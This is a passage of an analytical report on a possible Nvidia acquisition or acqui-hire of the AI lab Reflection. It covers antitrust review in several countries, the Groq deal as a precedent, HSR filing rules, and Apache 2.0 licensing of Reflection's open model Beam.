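The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority both opened in-depth reviews of Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, and either might examine this deal. France is already investigating Nvidia's conduct. South Korea could also review the deal because Reflection plans to build a data center there. Reflection's small revenue may keep the deal below some countries' usual thresholds for review, but several authorities can choose to review smaller deals.

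China's regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, can do so too. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy products together. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law in connection with that deal. China might also resist a Reflection deal because Reflection's supporters want its models to replace Chinese ones, though that is conjecture.

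An authority that didn't want to block the purchase could ask for conditions.

| Concern | Possible condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals get fewer or later chips | Nvidia supplies all labs on equal terms | Hard to check when every customer is waiting for chips |
| Reflection learns rivals' plans | Nvidia keeps customer information away from Reflection's staff | Outsiders would rarely see a breach |
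| New models work well only on Nvidia chips | Reflection supports other companies' hardware | Supporting a chip does not ensure good performance on it |
| Nemotron and Beam stop competing | Nvidia sells one of them | Without the staff, a buyer would get little that is not already free |

The first two conditions address the most serious objections, and Nvidia could accept both and still get what it was buying. China would be harder to satisfy. If it demanded equal supply for Chinese labs too, Nvidia could not comply without breaking US export controls, which stop it from selling its best chips in China.

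## Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Instead of buying Reflection, Nvidia could hire its staff and license its technology, as it did with two other startups in 2025. That September, it spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive of Enfabrica and license the startup's technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips, according to a letter to Huang from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). The Groq deal three months later was about twenty times larger and is the best guide to what Nvidia might offer Reflection.

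### The sequence

1. The buyer and the startup sign a license. If it is non-exclusive, the startup can grant the same rights to others.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants.
3. The buyer pays the startup, because the company owns the technology.
4. The startup's board passes most of the money on to shareholders, including employees who hold stock.
5. The startup carries on with new managers and whatever staff, customers and debts it still has.

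Employees come with a purchased company unless they resign, but in an acqui-hire each of them has to accept an offer, so a few people the buyer badly wants can hold out for better terms. Shareholders receive money from the company rather than by selling their shares, and they normally still own what is left of it.

### What Nvidia got from Groq

Groq designed chips for inference, or running AI models after training. On December 24, 2025, it licensed that technology to Nvidia. Its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia, and about 90% of the staff were to join them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Groq promised that its cloud service would run without interruption, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

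Nvidia got the right to use Groq's designs in its own future products. It bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). In March 2026, twelve weeks after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference system called the Groq 3 LPX, and it told investors that the system was in full production by August. Twelve weeks is far too short to design a chip from scratch, so Nvidia must have built on work Groq had already done, which means the license was valuable in its own right.

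Other companies can still ask Groq for a license, but Warren and Blumenthal argue that a license is worth much less now that the key engineers work for Nvidia. Anyone who licensed the designs today would get technology that is now developed mostly at Nvidia. The senators also point out that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

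### $17 billion or $20 billion?

Nvidia's accounts show a price of about $17 billion for the deal, not the $20 billion given in most reports. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing, with another $4 billion due within a year. A quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) shows that it still owed nearly all of the $4 billion on April 26.

Employee stock is the most likely explanation for the missing $3 billion. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years, and shares they have already earned are called vested. Axios reports that staff who moved to Nvidia got cash for their vested shares and, in place of the rest, Nvidia stock that vests over time. Under US accounting rules, stock that people must keep working to earn generally counts as pay for future work, so it would not appear in the price of the deal.

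Suppose an engineer had $1 million of vested Groq shares and $1 million of unvested ones. A journalist would count $2 million, while Nvidia would record $1 million as part of the deal and the rest as salary costs over the following years. Nvidia has not confirmed that this explains the gap. Some of the difference could also be cash Groq already had, since it had raised $750 million that fall. Any reported price for a Reflection deal could also include stock for the staff.

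In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded the other $14.4 billion, or 85%, as goodwill, which it attributes mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

### How Groq's investors and staff were paid

Axios' sources described different terms for each group:

| Group | What they were to receive |
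|---|---|
| Most shareholders | Payments based on a $20 billion valuation: about 85% at once, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026 |
| Employees joining Nvidia | Cash for vested shares, and Nvidia stock that vests over time for the others |
| About 50 of those employees | Cash for all their shares |
| Employees staying at Groq | Cash for vested shares, plus a financial interest in the continuing company |
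| Employees with less than a year at Groq | An exemption from the usual wait before any shares vest |

Groq could afford these generous terms because Nvidia paid so much. The deal was worth nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq in September 2025. The same multiple of Reflection's $27.5 billion valuation would be about $80 billion, and nobody has suggested paying that much. Reflection's newest investors would probably have to accept a far lower multiple than Groq's did.

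1789 Capital, which reportedly owns shares in Reflection, was also among Groq's backers.

### What is left of Groq

Groq still runs AI models for other companies and charges by the token. It has 13 data centers, according to *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026), and millions of developers use its service. It raised $650 million in June 2026 and another $350 million in August. Part of the June money came from earlier investors who, according to Groq (2026), chose to reinvest.

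In *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*, Dina (2026) notes that the August round valued Groq at $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the deal. If that figure includes the $1 billion raised over the summer, investors valued the rest of the company at roughly $2.5 billion, a respectable price given that it had just lost its founder and most of its staff.

Groq survived as a business, but it has mostly stopped competing with Nvidia and now depends more on it. Dina writes that Nvidia joined the August round, but Groq's announcement (2026) mentions only Nvidia's "planned participation," and SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) adds that Groq did not give an amount. Verdict reports that Groq will use some of the money to offer customers clusters of Nvidia chips.

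### What a license from Reflection would add

Nvidia can use Beam without a deal because Beam's license is free and covers patents that Reflection holds on what it released. A paid license would cover what Reflection has kept private.

The most valuable part of the technology might be any unreleased models. Reflection could have an early version of Beam's successor or a larger, partly trained model, though it has announced neither. A new team could continue from such a model instead of starting again.

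Reflection's training code and data would probably be more useful to Nvidia in the long run. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of practice tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Reflection's records of failed experiments could also save Nvidia time and chips. But if Reflection bought some of its data from other companies, it might need their permission to share that data with Nvidia.

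The license would also protect Nvidia from lawsuits by letting the engineers keep using what they know. Engineers can change jobs, but their old employer still owns its trade secrets. If 200 people left Reflection and built a similar system at Nvidia without a license, Reflection's remaining shareholders would have reason to sue. Nvidia might also want Reflection to cover any claims about the data used to train Beam, but that promise would be worth little if Reflection had hardly any money left.

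Nvidia valued Groq's technology at the cost of recreating it. By that measure, Reflection's technology would account for only a small part of a $20 billion deal, and the rest would be for the staff. Reflection's final training run cost at most about $300 million in chip rent, and the technology's share would still be small even if failed experiments, data and salaries cost several times as much. Reflection has about 230 employees, so the full $20 billion comes to about $87 million per employee.

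### Following a $20 billion fee

Nobody has reported a price for an acqui-hire of Reflection, so the $20 billion here is hypothetical. In this example, the 2026 funding round closed in full and Nvidia owns 9.1% of Reflection, the higher of the two estimates for that case. The investors who put in $2.5 billion in 2026 would also own 9.1%.

If Reflection paid out the whole fee, Nvidia would get back about $1.8 billion and its net cost would be $18.2 billion. The 2026 investors would also get $1.8 billion, a loss of about $700 million. The table shows how two changes would affect these amounts, before tax.

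| How Reflection distributes the fee | Nvidia receives | 2026 investors receive |
|---|---|---|
| All $20 billion, in proportion to shares | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 investors first get their money back, and the others share the rest | $1.75 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Reflection keeps $1.3 billion for its compute contracts and pays out the rest in proportion to shares | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

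The 2026 investors may not be able to insist on the second option. The usual right to be repaid first applies when a company is sold. The standard documents that many US startups use also treat an exclusive license of nearly all the company's technology as a sale, but a non-exclusive license may not count. Reflection's documents are private. Whether that right applies could become the main dispute among its shareholders, because some would lose money on a deal that made the founders very rich.

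Nvidia would be on both sides of that dispute. As the buyer, it would want a low fee, and as a shareholder it would get back only 9 cents of every extra dollar it paid. If Nvidia has a seat on Reflection's board, its director would probably have to stay out of the decision.

Taxes could change the result more than any of this. Nvidia says in its annual report that it can deduct the Groq goodwill from its taxable income. At the federal rate of 21%, $14.4 billion in deductions would eventually save it about $3 billion. A company usually doesn't get this benefit when it buys another company's shares. But Reflection would normally owe income tax on the fee, which at 21% could be as much as $4.2 billion before any offset for past losses. Its shareholders might owe tax on their payments too.

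### What would be left of Reflection

If 90% of the staff went to Nvidia, as at Groq, about 23 people would stay. They would have Beam, a hosted service, some agreements with government agencies and the planned data center in South Korea.

They would also be left with the company's bills. If the others left on January 1, 2027, Reflection would still have 36 monthly payments to make to SpaceX, totaling $5.4 billion, unless Nvidia or someone else took over the contract. If Reflection gave SpaceX notice to end the contract, it would owe about $1.3 billion, including its obligations under the Nebius contract, so that amount is set aside in the last row of the table.

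Nvidia might want to take over both contracts, because its new researchers would need chips immediately and Reflection's systems already run on the chips at Colossus 2. If Nvidia did not want the contracts, Reflection could try to rent the capacity to another company, which should be fairly easy while chips are scarce.

Reflection would be left weaker than Groq was. Groq kept its data centers and a service that developers already used, and could run both without designing another chip. Reflection rents its chips and gives away its main product, and Beam would soon be out of date. To train a successor, Reflection would need to hire a new team, probably while competing with Nvidia for the same people.

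### What happened after similar deals

In February 2026, three members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the antitrust authorities about a series of these deals. The table combines the terms in their letter with what the companies did next. The Wall Street Journal reported the payment to Character.AI.

| Company | Buyer | Reported payment | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Moved to AI products for businesses |
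| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Not announced | Kept a small team working on AI agents |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Kept its chatbot service, then went bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Sold to Cognition within days |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Runs a cloud service |

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI are the most similar to Reflection because they trained their own large models, but all three gave up trying to build leading ones. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that it was no longer trying to make next-generation models. Character.AI's interim chief executive told the FT much the same about his company in October 2024. Adept said at the time of its deal that it would focus on agents, because training ever larger models would have meant spending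 much of its time raising money.

Given Adept's explanation, the deals may not be to blame for everything that followed. Companies are more likely to accept such an offer when they are already struggling to pay for their plans, so some of these startups might have stopped training large models anyway. Five well-known cases can't show how often a company recovers, but they make it hard to believe that Reflection would keep producing models like Beam after losing most of its researchers.

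Character.AI had the worst outcome. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, 26 months after its founders went to Google, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December 2026 the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 1% of what Google reportedly paid for the license and the founders. But the deal with Google can't fully explain the bankruptcy, because Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, which would have threatened the company whoever was running it.

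Windsurf did better because it made a coding product that customers were already paying for, and Cognition wanted it. Another company could also buy Reflection's remaining business, perhaps a defense contractor or a cloud company that wants Reflection's government agreements. The price would probably be small compared with what Nvidia paid for the researchers.

The U.S. Senate letter also covers Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and several other customers then cut ties because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. Within weeks, Scale laid off 200 employees. Reflection could have a similar problem if Nvidia kept its shares after the acqui-hire, particularly with partners that make or rent out rival chips. But Reflection has fewer customers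 to lose, and they could keep using Beam whatever happened to the company.

### Would the staff stay at Nvidia?

The success of an acqui-hire depends mostly on whether people stay. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), J. Daniel Kim used US Census records that link workers to their employers to compare people who joined a company because it bought their startup with similar people it hired in the ordinary way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

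Kim's explanation is that acquired workers never chose their new employer. Those who seemed to prefer startups were the most likely to leave. People who left were more likely to start their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

If Nvidia hired 207 people from Reflection, 68 would leave in the first year at a 33% departure rate, and 25 would leave at the ordinary rate. The actual number would probably be closer to 25, because everyone hired would have chosen to accept an offer. Kim studied purchases of whole companies, in which many workers had no such choice.

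Nvidia can also pay people to stay. It usually gives employees restricted stock that generally vests over four years, so anyone who leaves early gives up a lot of money. That works less well for people who are already rich. About 50 people in the Groq deal were to get cash for all their shares, which removed one reason to stay, though Nvidia may have also given them new stock. Reflection's founders would probably ask for similar terms. They are also the people Nvidia would most need to keep, and they could most easily raise money for another startup.

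### Keeping talent from rivals

A company can also gain from hiring people just to keep them from a competitor. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) model this mathematically in *Startup Acquisitions: Acquihires and Talent Hoarding*, without data on real deals. In their model, either of two rival companies can buy a startup that competes with neither of them, and each is willing to pay extra because losing the startup's staff to the other would hurt it. The staff can end up at a big company even when their work would be more valuable at the startup, and consumers can be worse off.

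Suppose a team would create $10 billion of value by staying at its startup, but would add only $8 billion to a big company's profits. Those added profits alone would not justify paying enough to hire the team. If the big company would also lose $5 billion if a rival hired the team, though, it can afford to pay up to $13 billion. The team then moves, and the economy loses $2 billion of value.

This fits Groq better than Reflection. Groq's engineers designed chips that competed with Nvidia's, so another chipmaker could have used them to take Nvidia's customers. Reflection's researchers train models, and the companies most likely to hire them are AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta, which buy Nvidia's chips. If those developers train better models, Nvidia may well sell more chips. Nvidia would have more to fear if Reflection's staff went to Google or Amazon, which design their own chips, or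 to AMD, which wants to show that its hardware can train a leading model. Those companies could hire some of the researchers anyway, and Nvidia would have to outbid them for each person.

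## Which deals regulators must be told about, and what they can do

Under US law, companies must report some deals to the antitrust authorities and wait before completing them. Nvidia probably wouldn't have to do either for an acqui-hire, but the authorities could still challenge it afterward, because they can also challenge deals that companies don't have to report. The Justice Department is already investigating whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal to avoid a review.

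### What a purchase would involve

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department before large purchases of shares or assets. The minimum size for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*. Some deals worth up to $535.5 million are exempt if one of the companies is small, but any plausible price for Reflection is many times that amount. Nvidia would pay a filing fee of $2.46 million, the rate for deals worth at least $5.869 billion.

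The companies cannot file on the basis of early talks, because the federal *Transmittal Rules* (eCFR, 1978) require them to swear that they have signed a contract, a letter of intent or an agreement in principle. Filings are confidential, so Nvidia could file without the public knowing. If the authorities end the waiting period early, however, they publish a notice, which might be the first official sign of a deal.

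A filing starts a 30-day waiting period, during which the companies cannot complete the deal. Before it ends, the reviewing agency can send a second request for documents and information, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have answered. If Nvidia and Reflection filed on January 15, 2027, the first period would end on February 16, because a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. If the Justice Department sent a second request and the companies finished answering on June 30, they would have to wait until July 30.

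Companies often promise the authority more time than that. Nvidia could also withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which would give officials another 30 days to decide whether they need a second request. It could do this once without paying a new fee. When the wait is over, the authority has to ask a federal court for an injunction to stop the deal from closing, because it cannot forbid the deal itself.

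A company that fails to make a required filing faces a fine of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Over a year, that is at most $19.4 million. The 2025 maximum still applies because the government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 inflation figures they needed to raise it (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

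### What a larger stake would involve

Whether a share purchase must be reported depends on the value of all the shares in the company that the buyer would own afterward, including those it already has. After filing once, a buyer can keep buying for five years without filing again, until its holding reaches the next threshold. Three of the 2026 thresholds are $133.9 million, $267.8 million and $1.339 billion. According to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, the other two are 25% of a company, if that stake is worth more than $2.678 billion, and 50%, if it is worth more than $133.9 million.

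If Nvidia invested a hypothetical $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $30 billion, it would own shares worth $4.2 billion to $4.7 billion, so it would normally have to file. After that, it could raise its stake to just under 25% without filing again. To reach 25% at that price, it would have to invest a total of about $6.4 billion to $7.1 billion.

Nvidia might avoid a filing if it bought much less. A buyer is exempt if it ends up with 10% or less of the voting shares, whatever they are worth, and buys them "solely for the purpose of investment," according to the FTC (1996). At the same $30 billion valuation, Nvidia could invest roughly $300 million to $900 million and stay within 10%.

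But Nvidia may not qualify as a passive investor. If it decided to help manage Reflection, the exemption would not cover any later purchase. The FTC has long treated competing with a company, or nominating a director to its board, as a sign that an investor is not passive. Nvidia competes with Reflection through Nemotron. It is not public whether Nvidia filed before its October 2025 investment or relied on this exemption.

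A board seat could raise a separate problem under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, which restricts one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The size threshold for 2026 is $54.4 million, according to JD Supra's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*. The law makes an exception when the companies compete for few sales. That exception may well apply here because Nvidia gives Nemotron away.

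If Nvidia invested through a convertible note, it normally wouldn't have to file until the note converted into voting shares. An ordinary sale of chips to Reflection would need no filing, because the rules exempt new goods sold in the ordinary course of business. If Reflection paid for the chips with shares, Nvidia would have to apply the tests for share purchases.

### When a license counts as a purchase

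A company may also have to file when it buys assets, including patents. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2013), the FTC explained that an exclusive license is "substantively the same as buying the patent," because it bars everyone else, including the owner, from using the patent. FTC staff do not count a non-exclusive license as an asset purchase, because the owner can still use its technology.

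Because of this distinction, companies can often avoid a filing by drafting a license carefully. In one undated case, the owner of some technology had promised not to license it to anyone else but could still use it. FTC staff agreed that the license was non-exclusive. On that reasoning, Reflection could promise not to license its training code to Google or Amazon, and Nvidia might still not have to file. Staff advice is informal, though, and does not bind the commission.

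The FTC has closed one gap of this kind before. In 2009 its staff advised a drug company that it did not have to report a license that gave it the sole right to sell a product, because the owner had kept the right to manufacture it (FTC 2009). Its 2013 rule reversed that for drug patents. For filing purposes, the rule treats an owner that keeps only the right to manufacture for the licensee as having transferred the patent. The rule covers only the drug industry, but the FTC said that exclusive licenses in other industries might also require a filing, and told companies to ask its staff.

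Hiring people adds nothing to the total, because employees are not assets that their employer can sell. Other things Nvidia took could count, such as Reflection's customer contracts or an unreleased model that only Nvidia could use. Rented chips may be less of a problem, since a sublease is not an asset under an older staff interpretation.

The table applies the rules to each form of deal.

| Deal | Would Nvidia have to file? | Earliest completion |
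|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company | Yes | 30 days after filing, unless the authorities end the wait early |
| $2 billion of new shares | Almost certainly | The same |
| A few hundred million dollars of shares, with the stake at 10% or less | Only if Nvidia is not a passive investor | At once, if exempt |
| Convertible note | Probably not until it turns into shares | At once |
| Chip sale, lease or guarantee, with no shares involved | No | At once |
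| Hiring plus a non-exclusive license | Usually not | At once |
| Hiring plus an exclusive license | Probably | 30 days after filing, if required |

### The power to challenge any deal

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. It applies to deals of any size, including those that nobody reported. The government can also sue long after a deal has closed. In 1949 it sued the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares that du Pont had bought about thirty years earlier, and the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont in 1957.

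That case is relevant to a larger stake in Reflection. Du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and also sold it paint and fabric, and the Court was concerned that the shares helped du Pont keep other suppliers out. Nvidia would likewise own part of a company that buys its chips. But General Motors was the largest American carmaker, whereas Reflection uses a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so AMD would lose very little if Reflection never bought from it.

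Section 7 also defines assets broadly. The Federal Register notice cites a 1981 appeals court decision, SCM v. Xerox, that treats patents as section 7 assets. The notice adds that the FTC's rule on drug patents does not narrow the definition for other purposes. A court could therefore find that Nvidia had acquired assets from Reflection through a license it didn't have to report.

The filing rules also address attempts to avoid filing (16 CFR 801.90). If companies use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply," the authorities ignore it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of an owner who sells a chain of 20 hardware stores to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but the authorities would treat them as a single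 sale.

Whether a deal counts as a device for avoiding the reporting requirement depends on the companies' purpose. The FTC looks for other reasons to structure the deal that way, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*. The agency can also change its position on a common practice. Its 2003 guidance said that special dividends, which can shrink a company before a sale, were never avoidance devices, but FTC staff later withdrew that assurance without any new law.

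### The Groq inquiry

The New York Times reported on September 9, 2026, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

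If the department finds that Nvidia broke the rules, it could seek a fine, but the report said the department was unlikely to try to unwind the deal. The maximum daily penalty adds up to $18.4 million from December 24, 2025, to December 6, 2026. That is about 0.1% of the $17 billion price and less than the profit Nvidia made every 40 minutes in its October quarter. A fine that size would not deter Nvidia from doing the same again. An official finding of avoidance would matter more, because the authorities and courts could use it against later deals.

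An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed." Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the spokesperson defended the deal's result without saying whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid a review. Groq and the Justice Department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

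Neither Nvidia nor the department appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. The inquiry has lasted almost a year and could still end in a fine, a lawsuit or no action.

### How the argument would go for Reflection

An official who wanted to treat an acqui-hire of Reflection as an acquisition would probably start with what Nvidia got for its money. If the deal followed the Groq pattern, the price would be based on the value of the whole company, and Nvidia would get nearly all the staff, the right to use the private training code and data, and probably the next model.

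Nvidia's accounts would help the official's case. US accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it gains control of a business, and Nvidia recorded most of the Groq price as goodwill. If it did so again, it would be telling investors that it had acquired a business while telling the Justice Department that it had not. Nvidia would find that discrepancy awkward to explain in court, though it would not settle the case, because accounting and antitrust law define acquiring a business differently.

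Nvidia's position with regulators would be weaker than it was with Groq, because it already owns part of Reflection and may have rights over the company's decisions. An official could argue that the shares, the license and the hiring together gave Nvidia as much influence as a purchase would.

The official would also need evidence of why Nvidia chose this structure. If its internal messages showed that the main reason was to avoid a lengthy review, that would be close to what the avoidance rule requires.

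Nvidia's best answer is that control of Reflection never changed. Stanciuc notes that antitrust law generally focuses on control, which a non-exclusive license does not transfer. Reflection would still exist, its old shareholders would still own it, and the engineers could leave Nvidia whenever they liked. Even if officials disregarded the form of the deal, they would have to identify shares or assets that Nvidia had bought. Nvidia would own no more of Reflection than before, unlike the buyer in the hardware example, who ends up owning all 20 stores.

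Nvidia could also give other reasons for the structure. It might want the researchers but not the $5.4 billion of SpaceX payments or the uncertain project in South Korea. It may save taxes too, as it expects to with Groq. Under the FTC's approach, such reasons count in Nvidia's favor.

This defense works better against a fine for failing to file than against a lawsuit under section 7. The government won the du Pont case over a 23% stake, so it does not have to prove that Nvidia controls Reflection. But even if a court agreed that the acqui-hire was an acquisition, the government would still have to prove that the deal may substantially harm competition. That would be hard because Beam is new and trails several other open models.

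### What the FTC and the senators have asked for

On January 16, 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would investigate acqui-hires by large technology companies. Three weeks later, three senators urged both authorities to block or reverse such deals if they broke the law. In their letter, they called the Groq, Windsurf and Scale AI deals "de facto mergers" and cited the avoidance rule. In March, Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang that the Groq deal seemed designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators," according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026).

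Senators can ask questions and attract attention, but they cannot stop a deal. Ferguson's promise matters more because the FTC can investigate and sue. Still, the Justice Department is handling both the Groq and Hugging Face matters, so it would probably handle a Reflection deal too.

None of the three earlier investigations listed in the February letter is known to have led to a lawsuit or a fine. The FTC opened two of them in 2024, an investigation of Microsoft and Inflection and an informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept. Bloomberg reported the third, the Justice Department's investigation of Google and Character.AI, in May 2025. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all changed course or shrunk long before any ruling could have helped them.

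The FTC could address the problem more directly by requiring companies to report acqui-hires above a certain size. It writes the HSR rules with the Justice Department's agreement, and the drug patent rule shows that it can tell an industry which licenses to report. That rule took effect 16 months after it was proposed, so a similar one for acqui-hires would probably come too late for a Reflection deal in the next few months. The FTC does not appear to have proposed one.

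Colorado and Washington now also require notice of some mergers, according to the National Law Review's *As States Expand Notice Requirements, Updated HSR Thresholds Remain Paramount* (2026). These laws mostly require copies of federal filings, so they would matter for a purchase but have little effect on an acqui-hire that needs no federal filing.

### How Europe treated Microsoft and Inflection

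Microsoft's 2024 acqui-hire of Inflection is the best guide to how European authorities would treat a similar deal by Nvidia. Authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU all concluded that it amounted to a merger, but none stopped it.

| Authority | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Competition and Markets Authority | Cleared the deal in September 2024 | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
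| Germany's Federal Cartel Office | Decided in November 2024 that it could not review the deal | Inflection did too little business in Germany |
| European Commission | Dropped the case in September 2024 | The countries that had asked for a review withdrew their requests |

The British authority decided that the team and know-how Microsoft had gained from Inflection could count as a business, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. It cleared the deal after an initial review of about seven weeks because Inflection's chatbot had few British users. Reflection could make a similar argument about Beam. However, the authority would also consider that Reflection's competitors depend on Nvidia's chips, whereas Inflection's competitors did not depend on Microsoft for anything comparable.

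Britain made such deals easier to review in January 2025. The authority can now examine a deal if one company has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British sales, and the other has some connection to the country. Nvidia very probably meets the first condition, and a few British customers or staff might be enough for Reflection to meet the second.

Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, but the target must do substantial business in Germany. A Reflection deal would exceed that price, but it is unclear whether Reflection does enough business there, since downloads of a free model are harder to count than sales.

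Seven countries withdrew their requests for the European Commission to review the Inflection deal after a court ruling in an unrelated case. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, a cancer-test developer with no sales in the EU. The deal was too small for review under EU rules or those of the member countries, but France and several others asked the Commission to examine it, and the Commission prohibited it in 2022. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission cannot accept a case from a country that has no power to review the deal itself.

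The ruling limits the Commission, but regulators can still review or challenge some small deals. EU review normally requires at least two of the companies to have large sales in the EU, and Reflection almost certainly doesn't. But some countries, including Italy and Denmark, can require companies to notify them of deals below their usual thresholds and then refer those deals to the Commission, as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. Under a 2023 ruling by the same court, national authorities can also treat a completed purchase by a dominant company as an abuse of its position, even if the deal was too small for merger review.

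An acqui-hire would help Nvidia less in Europe than in the United States. All three authorities were willing to look past the form of the Inflection deal. Two of them did not review it because Inflection did so little business locally, and a lack of local business would protect a full purchase of Reflection from review just as well.

### How much an acqui-hire would save

Nvidia expects the Hugging Face purchase to take four to ten months, and a purchase of Reflection would probably take at least as long. It could take much longer, as Nvidia spent 17 months trying to buy Arm before giving up. But an acqui-hire could close the day the companies signed it. Saving even six months would matter a lot, because a model like Beam may be out of date within a year.

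An acqui-hire would also remove most of the risk that the government blocks the deal before Nvidia gets the staff. Afterward, a court could order Nvidia to give up its license or share the technology with others, but it could not order researchers to return to Reflection. That is presumably one reason the Justice Department is unlikely to try to unwind the Groq deal.

A purchase also carries more financial risk than an acqui-hire. If a purchase had a 25% chance of failing, and Nvidia would then owe Reflection $780 million, the same share of the price that it lost when its purchase of Arm failed, the expected cost would be $195 million. If Nvidia chose an acqui-hire instead and was certain to pay two years of the maximum fine for failing to file, it would owe $39 million.

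The larger risk of an acqui-hire may be its effect on the Justice Department's review of the Hugging Face purchase. If Nvidia used the same structure again while that review and the Groq inquiry were open, officials could more easily argue that it habitually avoids review. Nvidia could reduce that risk by asking FTC staff for advice before signing, but this would also alert the government to the deal.

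An acqui-hire is therefore likely to spare Nvidia the US filing and waiting period, but regulators would probably still investigate after the deal. For a company that mainly wants the researchers, that is much better than a review beforehand, and the Groq inquiry has so far done little to change this.

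## What a deal would mean for users of open models

Nvidia and Reflection can't take Beam away from people who have already downloaded it. But a deal could affect whether Reflection's next model is open, who fixes problems with Beam, and how well either model runs on chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

### What Beam's license allows

Beam uses the Apache 2.0 license, which is common in software projects. The license text, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, change and distribute the work. Neither Reflection nor a new owner could cancel that right. Either could delete Beam from Hugging Face, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere. The full model fits on an ordinary hard drive, so an organization that depends on Beam can easily keep its own copy.

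Companies that only use Beam internally have almost no duties. If they pass it on, they must include the license, mark the files they changed and keep the copyright notices. They can't use Reflection's trademarks, except to say where the model came from. Reflection gives no warranty, so users bear the risk if someone sues them over Beam's training data.

Users can lose rights only by filing a patent suit claiming that Beam infringes. They then lose the license to Reflection's patents on the day of filing, but keep the copyright license.

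A full purchase could widen the patent license for future models. The license treats a company and any parent that controls it as one entity. If an Nvidia-owned Reflection published a model on the same terms, users would probably get rights to any Nvidia patents that the model necessarily used. A minority investment would not have that effect.

But later versions do not have to be open. Under SPDX's text, anyone can put different terms on their own changes, so Nvidia, Reflection or any other company could improve Beam and keep the result private.

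A later version could also be open-weight but have stricter terms. Marshall reports that Meta requires products built on Muse Spark Open to display the model's name, and that companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it. Nvidia's recent terms are looser. Under its Open Model Agreement, Nvidia allows commercial use and modified versions and claims no ownership of what users generate (NVIDIA, 2026). It chose another permissive license, OpenMDW 1.1, for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

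### Who would decide on the next release

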